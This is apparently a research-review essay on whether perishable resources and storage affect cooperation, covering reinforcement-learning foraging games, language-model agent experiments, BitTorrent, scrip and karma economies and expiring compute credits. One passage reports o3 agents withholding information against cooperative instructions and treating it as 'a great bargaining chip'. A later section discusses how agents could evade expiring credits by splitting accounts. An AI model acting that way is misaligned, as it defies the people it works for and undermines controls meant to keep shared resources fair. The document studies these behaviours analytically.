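In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) got around this problem by giving agents time together. Four agents collected fruit on one side of a map and greens on the other. At every step they ate a little of whatever they carried, earning 1 point if they had both foods and 0.1 if they had only one. At night they lost points in the dark, so they gathered in a small area around a campfire.

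For a long time the agents waited there until morning, but after about 55,000 rounds of training they began to exchange food. Two agents would stand a square apart, each drop half a unit, then change places and pick up what the other had left. Garbus and Pollack estimate that an agent gained about 4.5 points from a completed swap and lost only 0.5 if its partner cheated. Even so, when the researchers took control of one agent and tried to take food without giving any, its partner always withdrew the offer.

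Outsiders found it easier to steal. The researchers intercepted food from seven of the eight pairs they tested. In one of the five main runs, an agent dealt with such interference by dropping some greens for a third agent, then trading elsewhere while the third agent collected them. When the researchers prevented this, the third agent got in the way of the trade. Garbus and Pollack compare the behaviour to tolerated theft among people and animals. It also resembles giving up food to be left alone, since the third agent could not fight for it.

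Both experiments concern trade between agents with different goods. Neither requires one partner to be in need while the other has plenty, so they provide little evidence about the exchange of surpluses, which storage should weaken if premise 2 is right.

### When agents could manage alone

Garbus and Pollack's agents traded less when they could do better alone. When the researchers cut the penalty for darkness from 10 to 3, agents stayed out for part of the night to gather both foods themselves, and they earned less in total than agents facing the harsher penalty. A higher fallback payoff thus left the group worse off, as storage did in the example of two households sharing their harvests.

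Stored food seems to have had a similar effect. Agents could carry food overnight, although they kept eating it, while anything left on the ground disappeared at dawn. Garbus and Pollack report that if the patches held too much fruit, an agent could gather fruit one day and greens the next and live partly on leftovers, so it had less to gain from exchange. This is premise 2 on a small scale, but they mention it as a limit of their design and give no measurements of it.

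The same agents gave food away when they had more than they could use. When each patch of one food held six units and each patch of the other held four, agents with the more plentiful food at first dropped some for nothing, because they would never run out. Their partners began to offer the scarcer food in return, and they eventually exchanged roughly equal amounts. In runs without a penalty for darkness, agents also dropped unwanted food, but hardly anyone reciprocated. Regular exchange developed only where the agents spent long periods together.

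Van der Gun's Wageningen thesis, *Resource distribution heterogeneity contributes to positive cooperator assortment*, uses a model to show how energy reserves can affect cooperation even when agents never give each other anything. In the model, 160 cooperators and 40 free riders are spread over 20 feeding sites. Cooperators spend energy to work a site, and everyone there benefits. The agents follow fixed rules and don't learn. They consider leaving a site only when their energy is below 50 and falling, so cooperators can gradually move away from free riders and end up together.

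Van der Gun found that cooperators grouped together moderately more when the sites were clumped than when they were evenly spaced, though the hoarding of energy partly hid the effect. Agents in the model can store unlimited energy. A cooperator with 100 units that loses 0.1 a step, for example, can stay among free riders for 500 steps before it considers leaving.

When van der Gun made agents need more food to survive, hoarding fell and cooperators grouped together more. But more free riders also died, which raises the measure of grouping even if no cooperator moves. Van der Gun also measured hoarding indirectly, by counting sites with at least one and a half times the average number of agents and no free riders leaving. This measures crowding rather than how much any agent stored.

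Stored energy may even be necessary for cooperators to group together in this model. Without it, free riders would leave soon after the cooperators and might arrive at the same new sites. Stored energy lets them stay longer, which gives the cooperators time to settle elsewhere. The thesis therefore doesn't show that hoarding generally harms cooperation. It also can't show whether hoarders would share less, because its agents have no way to share.

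### How to test decay directly

The models differ in how long food lasts and whether a partner can repay a gift, but none varies only the rate of decay.

| Model | What happens to uneaten food | Can a partner give something back? |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and Man, first task | Nobody stores it, because the possessor always has more | No |
| Yoshida and Man, open field | An agent can carry it, and it does not spoil | Yes |
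| Sanyal, corridor | The possessor can carry it, and it does not spoil | No |
| Johanson and colleagues | Agents carry it without loss | Yes, by trade |
| Garbus and Pollack | Carried food lasts until eaten, and food on the ground disappears at dawn | Yes, by exchange |
| van der Gun | Agents eat at once and store energy without limit | No |

A limited search found no experiment that varied the decay rate alone. Such a test could use two learning agents that stay together for a long time and find food independently, so that one often finds food when the other does not. Each could eat food, store it or give it away. Each agent's reward would depend only on its own state, so it would have a reason to share only if sharing benefited itself.

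The researchers would then change only two settings. One is the share of stored food that spoils at each step. After ten steps, an agent would still have 90 per cent of a stored meal at a decay rate of 1 per cent, 35 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent, and almost nothing at a rate of 50 per cent. The other setting is metabolic cost, the energy an agent uses at each step to stay alive. By combining several values of each, the researchers could separate the effect of spoilage from that of recurring need.

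Food would need some use besides survival, such as powering a task that earns points. Otherwise, agents that don't need to eat would have no use for food, and the result would be meaningless. This second use should have diminishing returns in every version, because without them agents don't benefit from exchanging surpluses.

Changing the decay rate also changes how much food the agents have, since spoilage destroys some of it. The researchers could run the test once with the same food supply at every decay rate, and once with extra food at faster rates so that an agent living alone eats equally well at all of them. If sharing differed between decay rates only in the first test, the difference in food would be the more likely cause.

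Johanson and colleagues' results suggest another precaution. Agents might fail to share because they never discover that sharing would benefit them. Some pairs should therefore learn to share with food that spoils quickly before the researchers slow the decay. If these pairs kept sharing but pairs trained only with slowly spoiling food never started, storage would be hindering agents from discovering the benefit of sharing rather than removing their incentive to share. The agents would also have to give enough weight to benefits that might come hundreds of steps later.

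The researchers should compare how well each agent does with its partner and alone, as well as counting gifts. The comparison measures the incentive to cooperate directly, while gift counts can mislead because an agent with a full store can spare more food even when it gains less from having a partner. If Premise 2 is correct, the difference between the two conditions will shrink as food lasts longer. If it shrinks much more when metabolic cost falls, then the absence of hunger matters more than the ability to store food. Replacing the partner with one that never gives would show whether an agent's gifts depend on getting food in return.

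Garbus and Pollack's campfire game would allow an easier first test, since its agents already exchange food. Researchers could enlarge the patches until leftovers began to reduce exchange, then make carried food disappear at dawn as well. If exchange recovered, the agents' ability to keep food overnight would probably have caused the decline.

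## Language-model agents with shared capacity and bounded targets

Agents that learn only from reward, like Yoshida and Man's, get all their habits from their rewards. Agents built on language models, the systems behind chatbots, already have habits when an experiment begins, because developers have trained them on human writing and then rewarded some kinds of answer over others. They might therefore share a surplus without gaining anything by it, or withhold one even though they would lose nothing by sharing. Most of the models in these experiments are older than today's best models.

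### Help that costs nothing

A forager whose meat will rot tonight loses nothing by giving it away. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put language-model agents in a similar position. Ten agents, all running the same model, worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent held some of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A completed task earned its agent $10,000. A public directory listed who held each piece, and messages were free and unlimited. An agent that sent a piece of information kept its own copy, so it lost nothing by helping. Every agent's prompt included instructions to maximize the company's total revenue and to cooperate.

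A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting every finished task. To find out why the models did worse, Yadav and colleagues ran two more versions of the game. In one, software made all the requests, so low output would suggest agents were not answering them. In the other, software answered all the requests, so low output would suggest agents were bad at asking for information or submitting tasks. The table gives output as a percentage of the 204 tasks.

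| Model | Requests answered, normal game | Output, normal game | Output when software asks | Output when software answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 108% | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88% | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 95% | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45% | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 60% | 17% | 15% | 95% |
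| GPT-4.1-mini | 77% | 6% | 30% | 14% |

A figure above 100 per cent in the first column means agents also sent information nobody had asked for. The column is only a rough guide, because Yadav and colleagues give lower response rates for several models in an appendix.

OpenAI's o3 could do the work, since it reached 95 per cent when software answered its requests, but it did badly when it had to answer other agents. Yadav and colleagues searched the agents' private reasoning for set phrases about withholding information or gaining leverage, and found them in 39 per cent of o3's entries. One entry described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". They found no such phrases in the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

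The evidence against o3-mini is weaker, although Yadav and colleagues also count it among the models that failed to cooperate. It answered most requests in the normal game, and its reasoning hardly ever mentioned withholding. Its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent when software made the requests automatically, which should have made the game easier. The large number of automatic requests may have confused it.

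General ability, as measured by chatbot users' rankings, correlated only weakly with performance here (0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a real link.

In this game the cost of helping, c, is zero, so by the c/b rule even a slight chance of a returned favour makes helping worthwhile. However, an agent that expects to bargain gives up something it could trade when it sends information for free. The information also stays useful, so its holder can wait for a better offer, which a forager with rotting meat can't do for long. A closer test of perishability would make each piece of information useless after a round or two.

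Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, still less than half the maximum possible. Explicit instructions to ask for what they needed, send what others asked for and submit at once doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83 per cent. Hiding public messages, other agents' earnings and the agent's own earlier reasoning raised GPT-4.1-mini's output from 12 tasks to 25. The same change seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15 per cent, though the margin of error was wide.

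They conclude that explicit instructions help models that lack competence, while bonuses help models that lack willingness. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this division, because it did badly when it had to answer requests, yet instructions helped it more than the bonus did. Some models may withhold information because they have not worked out that the shared goal requires them to send it.

### Capacity that nobody can save

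Unlike information, a place on a busy server can't be saved for later. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied this kind of resource using the El Farol problem, in which a bar is worth visiting only when it isn't too crowded. In each round, every agent either requested one unit of a resource or stayed out. Agents that made requests won if total requests were within capacity, and agents that stayed out won if the other agents' requests exceeded it. Agents knew the capacity and the number of players, and saw how many had made requests in recent rounds, but they could not communicate.

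With four agents and two places, large models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) exceeded capacity in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and small models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8 per cent. Four agents tossing coins would do so in 31.25 per cent. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs with large and small models may have differed in other ways, such as the personalities that the prompts gave the agents. With three agents and one place, agents described as cautious overloaded the system in 25 per cent of rounds, compared with 89 per cent for agents described as optimistic.

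Coin-tossing is a demanding standard for self-interested agents, because the payoffs encourage them to make requests more than half the time. If all four choose at random with the same probability, and none could do better by changing its own, the payoff rule implies that each makes a request in about 65 per cent of rounds and that together they exceed capacity in about 57 per cent. The small models came close to that. Even constant overload can be stable. If three of the four agents always make a request, they lose every round, but none of them would gain by staying out, because that would leave room, and an agent that stays out when there is room also loses.

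Taking turns would be better for everyone. If two agents used the places in odd rounds and the other two in even rounds, the system would never overload and each agent would win half the time, compared with about 28 per cent under random choice. Agents sharing a perishable flow can therefore benefit from reciprocity. An agent can't save its place for later, but it can let another agent use it now and have the favour returned next round. However, agents that can't communicate have to discover this pattern from attendance figures alone.

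Scarcity also affects which kind of agent best avoids overloading a shared system. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents sharing a system with places for one to six of them. With places for fewer than about half the agents, overload was lowest when agents chose independently at random, with a probability matched to the capacity. With more places, a mixture of models that adapted to past results almost never overloaded the system. Johnson infers that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should run identical, cheap software, while five chargers would justify more sophisticated software.

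These results are weak evidence of how language models behave when they make their own decisions. Johnson used very small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, and only to predict the next attendance figure. Outside code turned the predictions into decisions and supplied the rules for learning and forming groups. Agents could also win a round without getting the resource. When there was only one place, some agents won 84 per cent of rounds even though the system overloaded in 91.5 per cent. A request can succeed only in a round without overload, so nearly all of those wins came from not requesting the resource.

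Newer models have a different problem. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each agent one job to finish on either of two simulated servers. In their main comparison of models, nine agents had one round left before the deadline. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. Server A had just recovered from a failure. The status report still listed it as unavailable, but every agent saw a record of a job that had succeeded there.

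GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all of their requests to A. They completed about six of a possible eight jobs, and both places on B went unused. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent most of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs on average. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 74 per cent, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

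Each agent's goal was to finish its own job, and B would have served it for certain, while joining eight others at A gave it only a six-in-nine chance, so greed can't explain this result. But agents with identical prompts had no way to decide which of them should go elsewhere. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, Sol and Gemini completed about 7.4 jobs. Giving the whole group the same number brought no such gain. Even with different numbers, Luna and Haiku sent almost every request to A, and Haiku spread its requests only when an explicit rule told agents with low numbers to use B.

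Agents that waste perishable capacity this way may be willing to cooperate but need a way to divide the capacity. More time also helps. When Ezaki and colleagues allowed one more round before the deadline, Haiku and Luna finished every job they could have finished. The unused places on B were still lost, but the jobs could wait. Queueing jobs can therefore make up for some of the capacity that can't be stored.

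### Caps, norms and prices

Someone who manages a shared flow can also limit what each agent takes. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested such limits in a one-round game. Four agents shared 100 units of computing. Each saw how much all four tasks needed, then requested an amount. If the requests exceeded 100 in total, each agent received a proportional share. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

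In some versions, software cut any request above 30 down to 30. Telling agents about this cap led a few of them to request exactly 30 when they needed less. Among agents instructed to maximize their own side's payoff, such requests rose from 0 to 7 out of 256. Among those instructed to maximize everyone's welfare, they rose from 2 to 16. Adding an instruction to treat 30 as a ceiling and request only what the task needed reduced both numbers to zero. The agents seem to have taken 30 as a suggested amount. They were not hoarding for the future, because the game ended after one round.

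Abdullah X also found that, without a cap, GPT-4.1 Mini agents wasted more when they pursued total welfare than when they pursued their own payoffs. Agents pursuing their own payoffs requested no more than they needed, and the allocation was 99.7 per cent efficient. Agents pursuing total welfare requested far too much, and efficiency fell to 82.5 per cent. Some of them reasoned that the group's needs justified a larger request, and several reasoned this way at once.

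Every restriction helped these well-meaning agents. Efficiency rose to 90.3 per cent with the visible cap, 93.0 per cent with the cap and the added instruction, 95.8 per cent with a hidden cap and 96.8 per cent with *congestion pricing*, in which using a resource costs more when demand is high. The cap may have worked less well than pricing because it also restricts agents that need more than 30 units. Abdullah X found these differences after the main analysis and in only one model, so they are hypotheses to test. They suggest that selfish agents can share a flow well if each wants only a limited amount.

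### Targets that a model should not exceed

An agent with a bounded goal should leave any surplus for others once it has enough. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) describes tests, first released in 2024, of whether AI agents can pursue such goals. The agents move around a small grid. In the homeostasis tests, they must eat, and in some versions drink, and they lose points for having too much or too little. Other tests include food that regrows only if the agent leaves some of it, and gold and silver that bring diminishing returns. In the sharing test, two agents share a single food source that only one can use at a time.

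Pihlakas ran one language model, GPT-4o mini, once on each test. On the basic homeostasis test it scored −92.75, slightly worse than an agent moving at random and far below the 8.20 that simple handwritten rules achieved. Some reinforcement-learning agents got exactly the same score on a version with a fixed map. Because the scores are identical, these agents and the language model probably all failed by never eating rather than by eating too much.

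GPT-4o mini did much better at sharing food. It scored 11, compared with 41.5 for the handwritten rules and between −82 and −90 for the reinforcement-learning agents. However, an agent earned points whenever it let the other one eat and lost none for overeating, so the result provides little evidence about whether agents share because they have enough.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid, so a model only had to choose numbers. They ran GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku ten times each, for 100 steps a run. In the simplest homeostasis task, the model saw its current level of some bodily quantity and decided how much to consume. Random changes pushed the level up or down, and the model lost reward if the level strayed too far from the target. Both models mostly succeeded.

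With two independent targets, both models sometimes drifted into consuming without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then consumed more and more of one resource and finished 227 units above that target. In another, it raised its consumption by 5 units at a time until it was taking 325 in a single step, and it finished almost 11,000 units above the target. In both runs it kept the other level under control.

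The models also had trouble balancing two resources with diminishing returns. At each step, they could collect ten units, divided between the two however they liked. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split, then collected only one resource from the eleventh step onwards. It finished with 1,076 units of that resource and 154 of the other. If the reward for another unit was inversely proportional to the total already collected, a unit of the neglected resource would by then have been worth seven times as much. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped but did not end such failures.

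In a task with regrowing food, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, whereas GPT-4o mini often took too little. Late in one run, GPT-4o mini cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units, and the stock returned to its maximum of 20 after each one. It could have taken 4 every time without reducing the stock, so the smaller harvests wasted food.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, or fall back on maximizing because that is usually what training rewards, but they don't claim to have established the cause. They chose their examples to illustrate types of failure and did not report how often each type occurred. Their February 2026 revision still covers only these two models, both now old, so newer models may no longer drift this way.

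The drift resembles hoarding, but Omohundro's reason for acquiring resources doesn't apply, because GPT-4o mini had a bounded goal, lost reward by exceeding it and could not use the excess later. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will leave a surplus for others just because its instructions set a limit.

### Incentives or habits

The eight models in Yadav and colleagues' game had the same instructions and payoffs, yet their output ranged from 6 to 79 per cent of what was possible. Since incentives can't explain that difference, it must come from the models' skill or from habits they acquired in training.

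Incentives had some effect, as o3's response to the bonus shows. But in some of these experiments, behaviour also changed substantially when agents were given a sentence about personality, a visible number or a list of steps, none of which altered what they stood to gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped without being rewarded for it. GPT-4o mini accumulated resources it could not use, and in *BioBlue* it went on losing reward for dozens of steps. For the models tested so far, habits seem to explain more than incentives do, which makes the four premises a poor guide to how such agents will behave.

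That could change if developers increasingly train agents by rewarding success at long tasks, which might make the agents more responsive to what they can gain. None of these experiments compared versions of a model trained in different ways, so they can't show which part of training produced the habits.

They also never varied whether unused capacity could be saved, which is the comparison needed to test premise 2. Researchers could use Mori and Johnson's game to compare agents that could store unneeded units with agents whose unused units vanished after each round. A model that followed its incentives would request more when it could store units, at least until it had enough, so one that requested just as many in both versions would be acting from habit.

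## Tokens, hoarders and expiry dates in computer networks

Programs on computer networks have traded favours since at least the early 2000s. Some traded bandwidth, which nobody can save, and others traded tokens, which last until someone spends them. These programs don't need food, and designers decide how long the programs' wealth lasts, so they are useful to compare with the agents in premise 3.

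### Trading bandwidth

BitTorrent distributes large files by dividing them into pieces. The computers downloading a file, called *peers*, send one another the pieces they have. As Cohen explained in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (2003), this moves the cost of uploading from the original host to the downloaders, who often pay nothing extra for it. Unused upload capacity can't be saved for later, so a peer with some to spare loses almost nothing by helping. Two peers often hold different pieces, so both can gain at once, whereas Whitlock and colleagues' animals had to wait for their fortunes to reverse.

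Peers still need a reason to upload as well as download. Bhayani's *BitTorrent's Choke Algorithm* describes the usual rule. Every ten seconds, a peer checks which others have been sending it data fastest. It uploads to the top three and to a fourth chosen regardless of past service, which gives newcomers a start and may reveal a better partner. This is a form of tit for tat, but a peer doesn't match the amount it receives. The University of Washington's *Bittyrant* notes explain that a peer divides its upload capacity equally among those it serves, so a partner gets nothing extra for sending more than it must to be chosen.

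Selfish programs can exploit this. Suppose, for illustration, that a peer can upload 100 kilobytes a second and sends 25 to each of four partners, which each send 25 back. If 10 is enough to stay among each partner's favourites, the peer could serve ten partners instead and receive 250 in total. BitTyrant, a modified program, works on this principle. According to *On the Robustness of BitTorrent Swarms to Greedy Peers* (Carra, Neglia and colleagues), it keeps adjusting what it sends to each partner to find the contribution that maximizes its own download speed.

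Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2007), in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, tested BitTyrant on real downloads and found a median improvement of 70 per cent for a peer with an upload capacity of one megabit a second. They also found that average performance could fall if every peer used BitTyrant, because other peers had depended on the capacity that ordinary peers gave away without direct benefit to themselves.

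*Clustering and Sharing Incentives in BitTorrent Systems* reports an experiment with 40 peers whose upload limits ranged from 20 to 200 kilobytes a second. Fast peers mostly served other fast peers, and those that uploaded more finished downloading sooner. The paper also concludes that free riders, which refuse to upload, typically download more slowly than they would if they followed the rules.

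Tit for tat stops working once a peer has the whole file. Its spare bandwidth is as perishable as before, but it no longer needs anything from the others, so it gets nothing in return for uploading more. This supports the second half of premise 1, that a giver must later be in need. *Building Better Incentives for Robustness in BitTorrent* (2011) proposes giving each peer a long-term identity, so that others can reward it for staying to upload. A peer that uploaded for an hour would then earn a claim on others' bandwidth that lasts until its next download.

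### Tokens and the babysitting co-op

A *scrip system* makes such claims explicit. A program earns a token when it serves another and spends one when it wants service. The tokens are an artificial currency and keep their face value forever.

Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2007) introduce the problem in *Optimizing Scrip Systems* with the example of the Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op, a group of parents in Washington who paid one another in coupons worth half an hour of babysitting. At one point most couples wanted to save coupons, so they went out less and looked for more babysitting. But a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out, so nobody could build up savings. Issuing more coupons solved the problem until there were so many that most couples felt rich and stopped offering to babysit.

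In the model, one agent at a time wants a service, which raises that agent's utility by b and lowers the provider's by c. The price is always one token. Agents that can provide the service may volunteer, and the system picks one volunteer at random. Kash and colleagues show that agents do about as well as they can by volunteering only while they hold fewer than some threshold number of tokens.

The threshold exists because an extra token is useful only after the agent has spent all its others. If that takes T years and the agent discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, the token is worth 0.95^T × b today. The agent should work for it as long as c/b is smaller than 0.95^T. If c is a tenth of b, it should keep working until the next token would go unused for about 45 years. An agent that didn't discount the future would have no threshold and would work for as long as anyone paid it.

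### A worked example with a hoarder

Suppose 100 agents each stop working when they hold four tokens. The table uses Kash and colleagues' formula for how tokens spread among agents over time, and assumes that a request fails only if the buyer has no token or nobody is willing to work.

| Tokens held by the 100 agents | Agents with no token | Requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 46% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% |
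| 300 | 5% | 5% |
| 400 | 0% | 100% |

More money helps until every agent holds four tokens. Then nobody will work, which Kash and colleagues call a *monetary crash*. Real agents would also lower their thresholds when tokens are plentiful, so a crash can come sooner than the table suggests. In an example from Kash, Friedman and Halpern's *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2012), a longer treatment of the same model, the system works well with an average of 10.25 tokens per agent but crashes at 10.5.

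Suppose the agents hold 200 tokens and a hoarder joins them. It serves anyone who asks, never buys anything and accumulates 100 tokens. The others are left with 100, so the share of requests that fail rises from 20 to 46 per cent. If they respond by raising their threshold to six, the failure rate rises to 49 per cent. The hoarder works more than anyone else, but it still does this damage because its customers run out of tokens.

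If the designer issues another 100 tokens, the failure rate returns to 20 per cent. If the agents had started with 400 tokens, the hoarder would have helped them. It would have kept working when no other agent would, and once it had taken 100 tokens out of circulation, only 5 per cent of requests would fail.

Kash and colleagues proved in general that, with a fixed money supply, adding hoarders never makes ordinary agents better off and can make them worse off. A designer can offset the loss by adding money, and the hoarders prevent a crash because they will accept any number of tokens. But a hoarder that never stops collecting will eventually take the new tokens too, so the designer may have to keep issuing more.

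This remedy works because tokens take almost no resources to make. Nobody can replace hoarded processors or electricity by changing a number in a ledger. Hoarders may also cheat to add to their collections. Kash and colleagues mention SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search radio signals for signs of alien life. Some contributors returned fake results to climb its rankings.

Durable tokens also leave agents with a reason to pool their risk of running out. In the example with 200 tokens, each agent has none 20 per cent of the time. If two agents with independent balances shared their tokens, the pair would have none only 4 per cent of the time. Kash and colleagues found that such groups usually also benefit outsiders, because their members need to work less often and leave more paid work for others.

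### Money that loses value

A designer can charge for holding tokens instead of replacing hoarded ones. In *The Natural Economic Order* (1916), the merchant Silvio Gesell argued that sellers are at a disadvantage because their goods rot or rust while a buyer's money does not. He proposed making money lose value too, by requiring holders to buy stamps regularly to maintain a note's face value.

In 1932 and 1933, during the Depression, the Austrian town of Wörgl paid for public works with notes that needed a stamp worth 1 per cent of their face value every month. According to contemporary accounts, the notes changed hands quickly, residents paid overdue taxes and unemployment fell before Austria's central bank stopped the scheme. However, spending on roads and other works in a severe slump could have produced much of the improvement by itself. Nobody ran the same programme with notes that kept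 their value, so Wörgl is weak evidence about the effect of the stamps.

Holders could also exchange the notes for ordinary Austrian schillings at a loss of 2 per cent. Anyone saving for more than two months lost less by exchanging the notes than by continuing to buy stamps.

A currency that decays at a steady rate limits how much anyone can save. If an agent adds s credits a week and its balance loses a fraction r each week, the balance stops growing at s/r. An agent that saves one credit a week at a decay rate of 5 per cent can never hold more than 20 credits.

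### Karma

In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) studied credits, called *karma*, that users can't buy with money. Suppose two driverless cars reach a crossing at the same time. Each bids some of its karma, and the higher bidder goes first and pays its bid. In one version the payment goes to the other car, and in another the system divides it among all users. The right to go first is perishable, but a car that gives way can save its karma and bid it later, when it is in a hurry.

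If users paid with money, the wealthy could go first every time, which is one reason people have resisted road pricing. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) notes that redistributing the karma that users spend keeps the total constant, so the scheme can run indefinitely.

Elokda and colleagues simulated agents that were usually in no hurry but occasionally had an urgent need, which they could often see coming. The agents bid little on ordinary days and saved for urgent ones. If they cared enough about the future, the resource went to the agent that needed it more almost as often as it would have under an all-knowing planner.

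Frequent emergencies brought no advantage. In one test, half the population had an urgent need 10 per cent of the time and the other half had one 50 per cent of the time. The second group won 46 per cent of its contests, whereas the planner would have given it 60 per cent.

Agents hoarded karma when they valued the distant future as much as the present. They bid one unit when their need was urgent and nothing otherwise, however much karma they had. The resource still mostly went to those who needed it, but access became much less equal, and many agents had no karma when an urgent need arose. This matters for premise 3, because an AI agent that expects to run indefinitely might discount the future very little.

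As a remedy, Elokda and colleagues suggest letting karma expire through a tax. It takes 0.005k² from an agent with k units and divides the proceeds equally among all users. An agent with 10 units, the average in their simulations, is taxed 0.5, or 5 per cent of its balance, while an agent with 40 is taxed 8, or 20 per cent. They tested the tax on a population in which only half the agents were patient. Without it, the patient agents built up much more karma and won somewhat more often. The tax removed most of that difference. They recommend it for agents that don't discount the future at all, but did not include any in the test.

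Elokda and colleagues know of only one real scheme that resembles karma. Food banks in the United States receive shares, which they use to bid for donated food. The food spoils but the shares don't, so a food bank with full shelves has a reason to let another take a delivery.

### Currencies for AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest similar tools for AI agents that trade with one another. They expect a large economy of such agents to emerge and want its designers to control how easily trouble inside it can spread to the human economy. One option is a special currency for agents, possibly tied to shared computing power. Each person's agent might start with the same amount and use it to bid for computing time, data or priority on that person's behalf.

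Tomašev and colleagues cite the karma research and draw on work on local community currencies, which recommends fast circulation to prevent hoarding and strict limits on exchange with other currencies. They don't specify how fast agents' credits should lose value, and they don't test any design. They also accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents must deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money. An agent could therefore use any point of exchange to move its savings out of a currency that expires.

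### Can agents escape the expiry date?

*Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that expiry dates on computing credits would fail because the advantage would shift to other resources. In its thought experiment, equally brilliant artificial minds share a limited supply of computing power. If their society limits how much each may hold, the advantage moves to better data, better algorithms, the physical machines or influence over the rules. If computing credits expire, "the value just relocates to whatever doesn't expire". The post concludes that rules should restrict what credits can buy, not how long they last. It offers no data.

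How serious the objection is depends on which of these conversions a designer can prevent.

| How an agent might preserve the value of expiring credits | Can a designer prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Sell them for money | Mostly, by forbidding transfers, although an agent could still sell the use of its account |
| Run other agents' jobs for payment | Only by inspecting jobs or payments |
| Use them to produce data, software or a better model | Not without preventing useful work |
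| Do favours that other agents will remember | Not while agents can recognize one another |
| Spread its balance over several accounts | Largely, if each account must belong to a different person |

Splitting a balance across several accounts would defeat the karma tax. An agent with 40 units in one account pays 8, but four accounts with 10 units each pay 2 in total, and each collects a share of the proceeds. Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring proof that a unique human is behind each account. Designers can also decide whether credits for one resource are valid for another. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* that a city could run a single karma system for electricity and transport or keep the two separate. Separate systems would stop a user from saving credits from one to dominate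 the other.

The objection is strongest for data and software, because much computing is done to produce things that last. Expiring credits therefore can't stop an agent from becoming rich or powerful, but they can stop it from keeping credits out of use, which was the harm hoarders did in Kash and colleagues' model. An agent that spends its credits on writing software uses the machines, and other agents may be able to buy the software.

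Agents can store value despite expiry dates by doing favours that others remember, and a designer might want to allow this. An agent whose credits expire tonight, like the forager whose meat will rot, can gain by running a neighbour's job if it will need computing time later. If a designer blocked all such favours to stop agents from storing value, it would also remove this incentive to cooperate.

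Expiry also makes it harder to plan. If credits lose 5 per cent a week, an agent that sets aside 10 of them for a job ten weeks away will have about 6 left. An agent that can save only one credit a week will never have enough for a job that requires 30. A fixed expiry date gives an agent with credits left on the last day a reason to run jobs that are hardly worth running.

Credits that expired after every round would leave agents with nothing to save, and simulations by Elokda and colleagues suggest how much could be lost. In these simulations, agents that cared only about the present bid all their karma every time. When winners paid losers directly, the outcome was no better than tossing a coin, because nobody had saved for an urgent need. Redistributing the payments preserved some turn-taking but did not make the scheme efficient.

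A tax that rises with the balance avoids much of this loss, since under Elokda and colleagues' formula an agent with 2 units pays only 1 per cent. The tax is hardest on agents that need a lot of computing at long intervals, because an agent saving for one large job can have the same balance as a hoarder. A designer could exempt savings for a declared purpose, but would then have to check that agents spent them as declared.

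## Other reasons to cooperate when value lasts

An agent whose credits never expire might save enough to pay for everything it will ever need. Premise 4 is that nothing else would then give it as strong a reason to cooperate as hunger and spoilage give a forager. Whether that is true may depend on the partner, because another AI agent could offer things that a person can't.

### Patience and the fallback payoff

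Savings raise what an agent gets if it doesn't cooperate, so a partner adds less. But an agent that doesn't age may deal with the same partner for much longer, which makes the partner more valuable.

To compare the two effects, suppose an agent gains G in every round by cooperating instead of going alone, and must pay a cost of 1 now to keep its partner. Its *discount factor*, d, is the value it puts today on one unit that will arrive next round. Its gains from next round onwards are worth G × (d + d² + d³ + …), which adds up to G × d/(1 − d). Paying is therefore worthwhile when

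G × d/(1 − d) ≥ 1.

G has to be at least about 0.11 when d = 0.9, but only about 0.01 when d = 0.99. If savings cut the gain from a partner to a tenth of what it had been, an increase in patience from d = 0.9 to d = 0.99 would make up for the loss. But no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile for an agent that does at least as well alone, like the safest loners in the survival games, because G is then zero or less.

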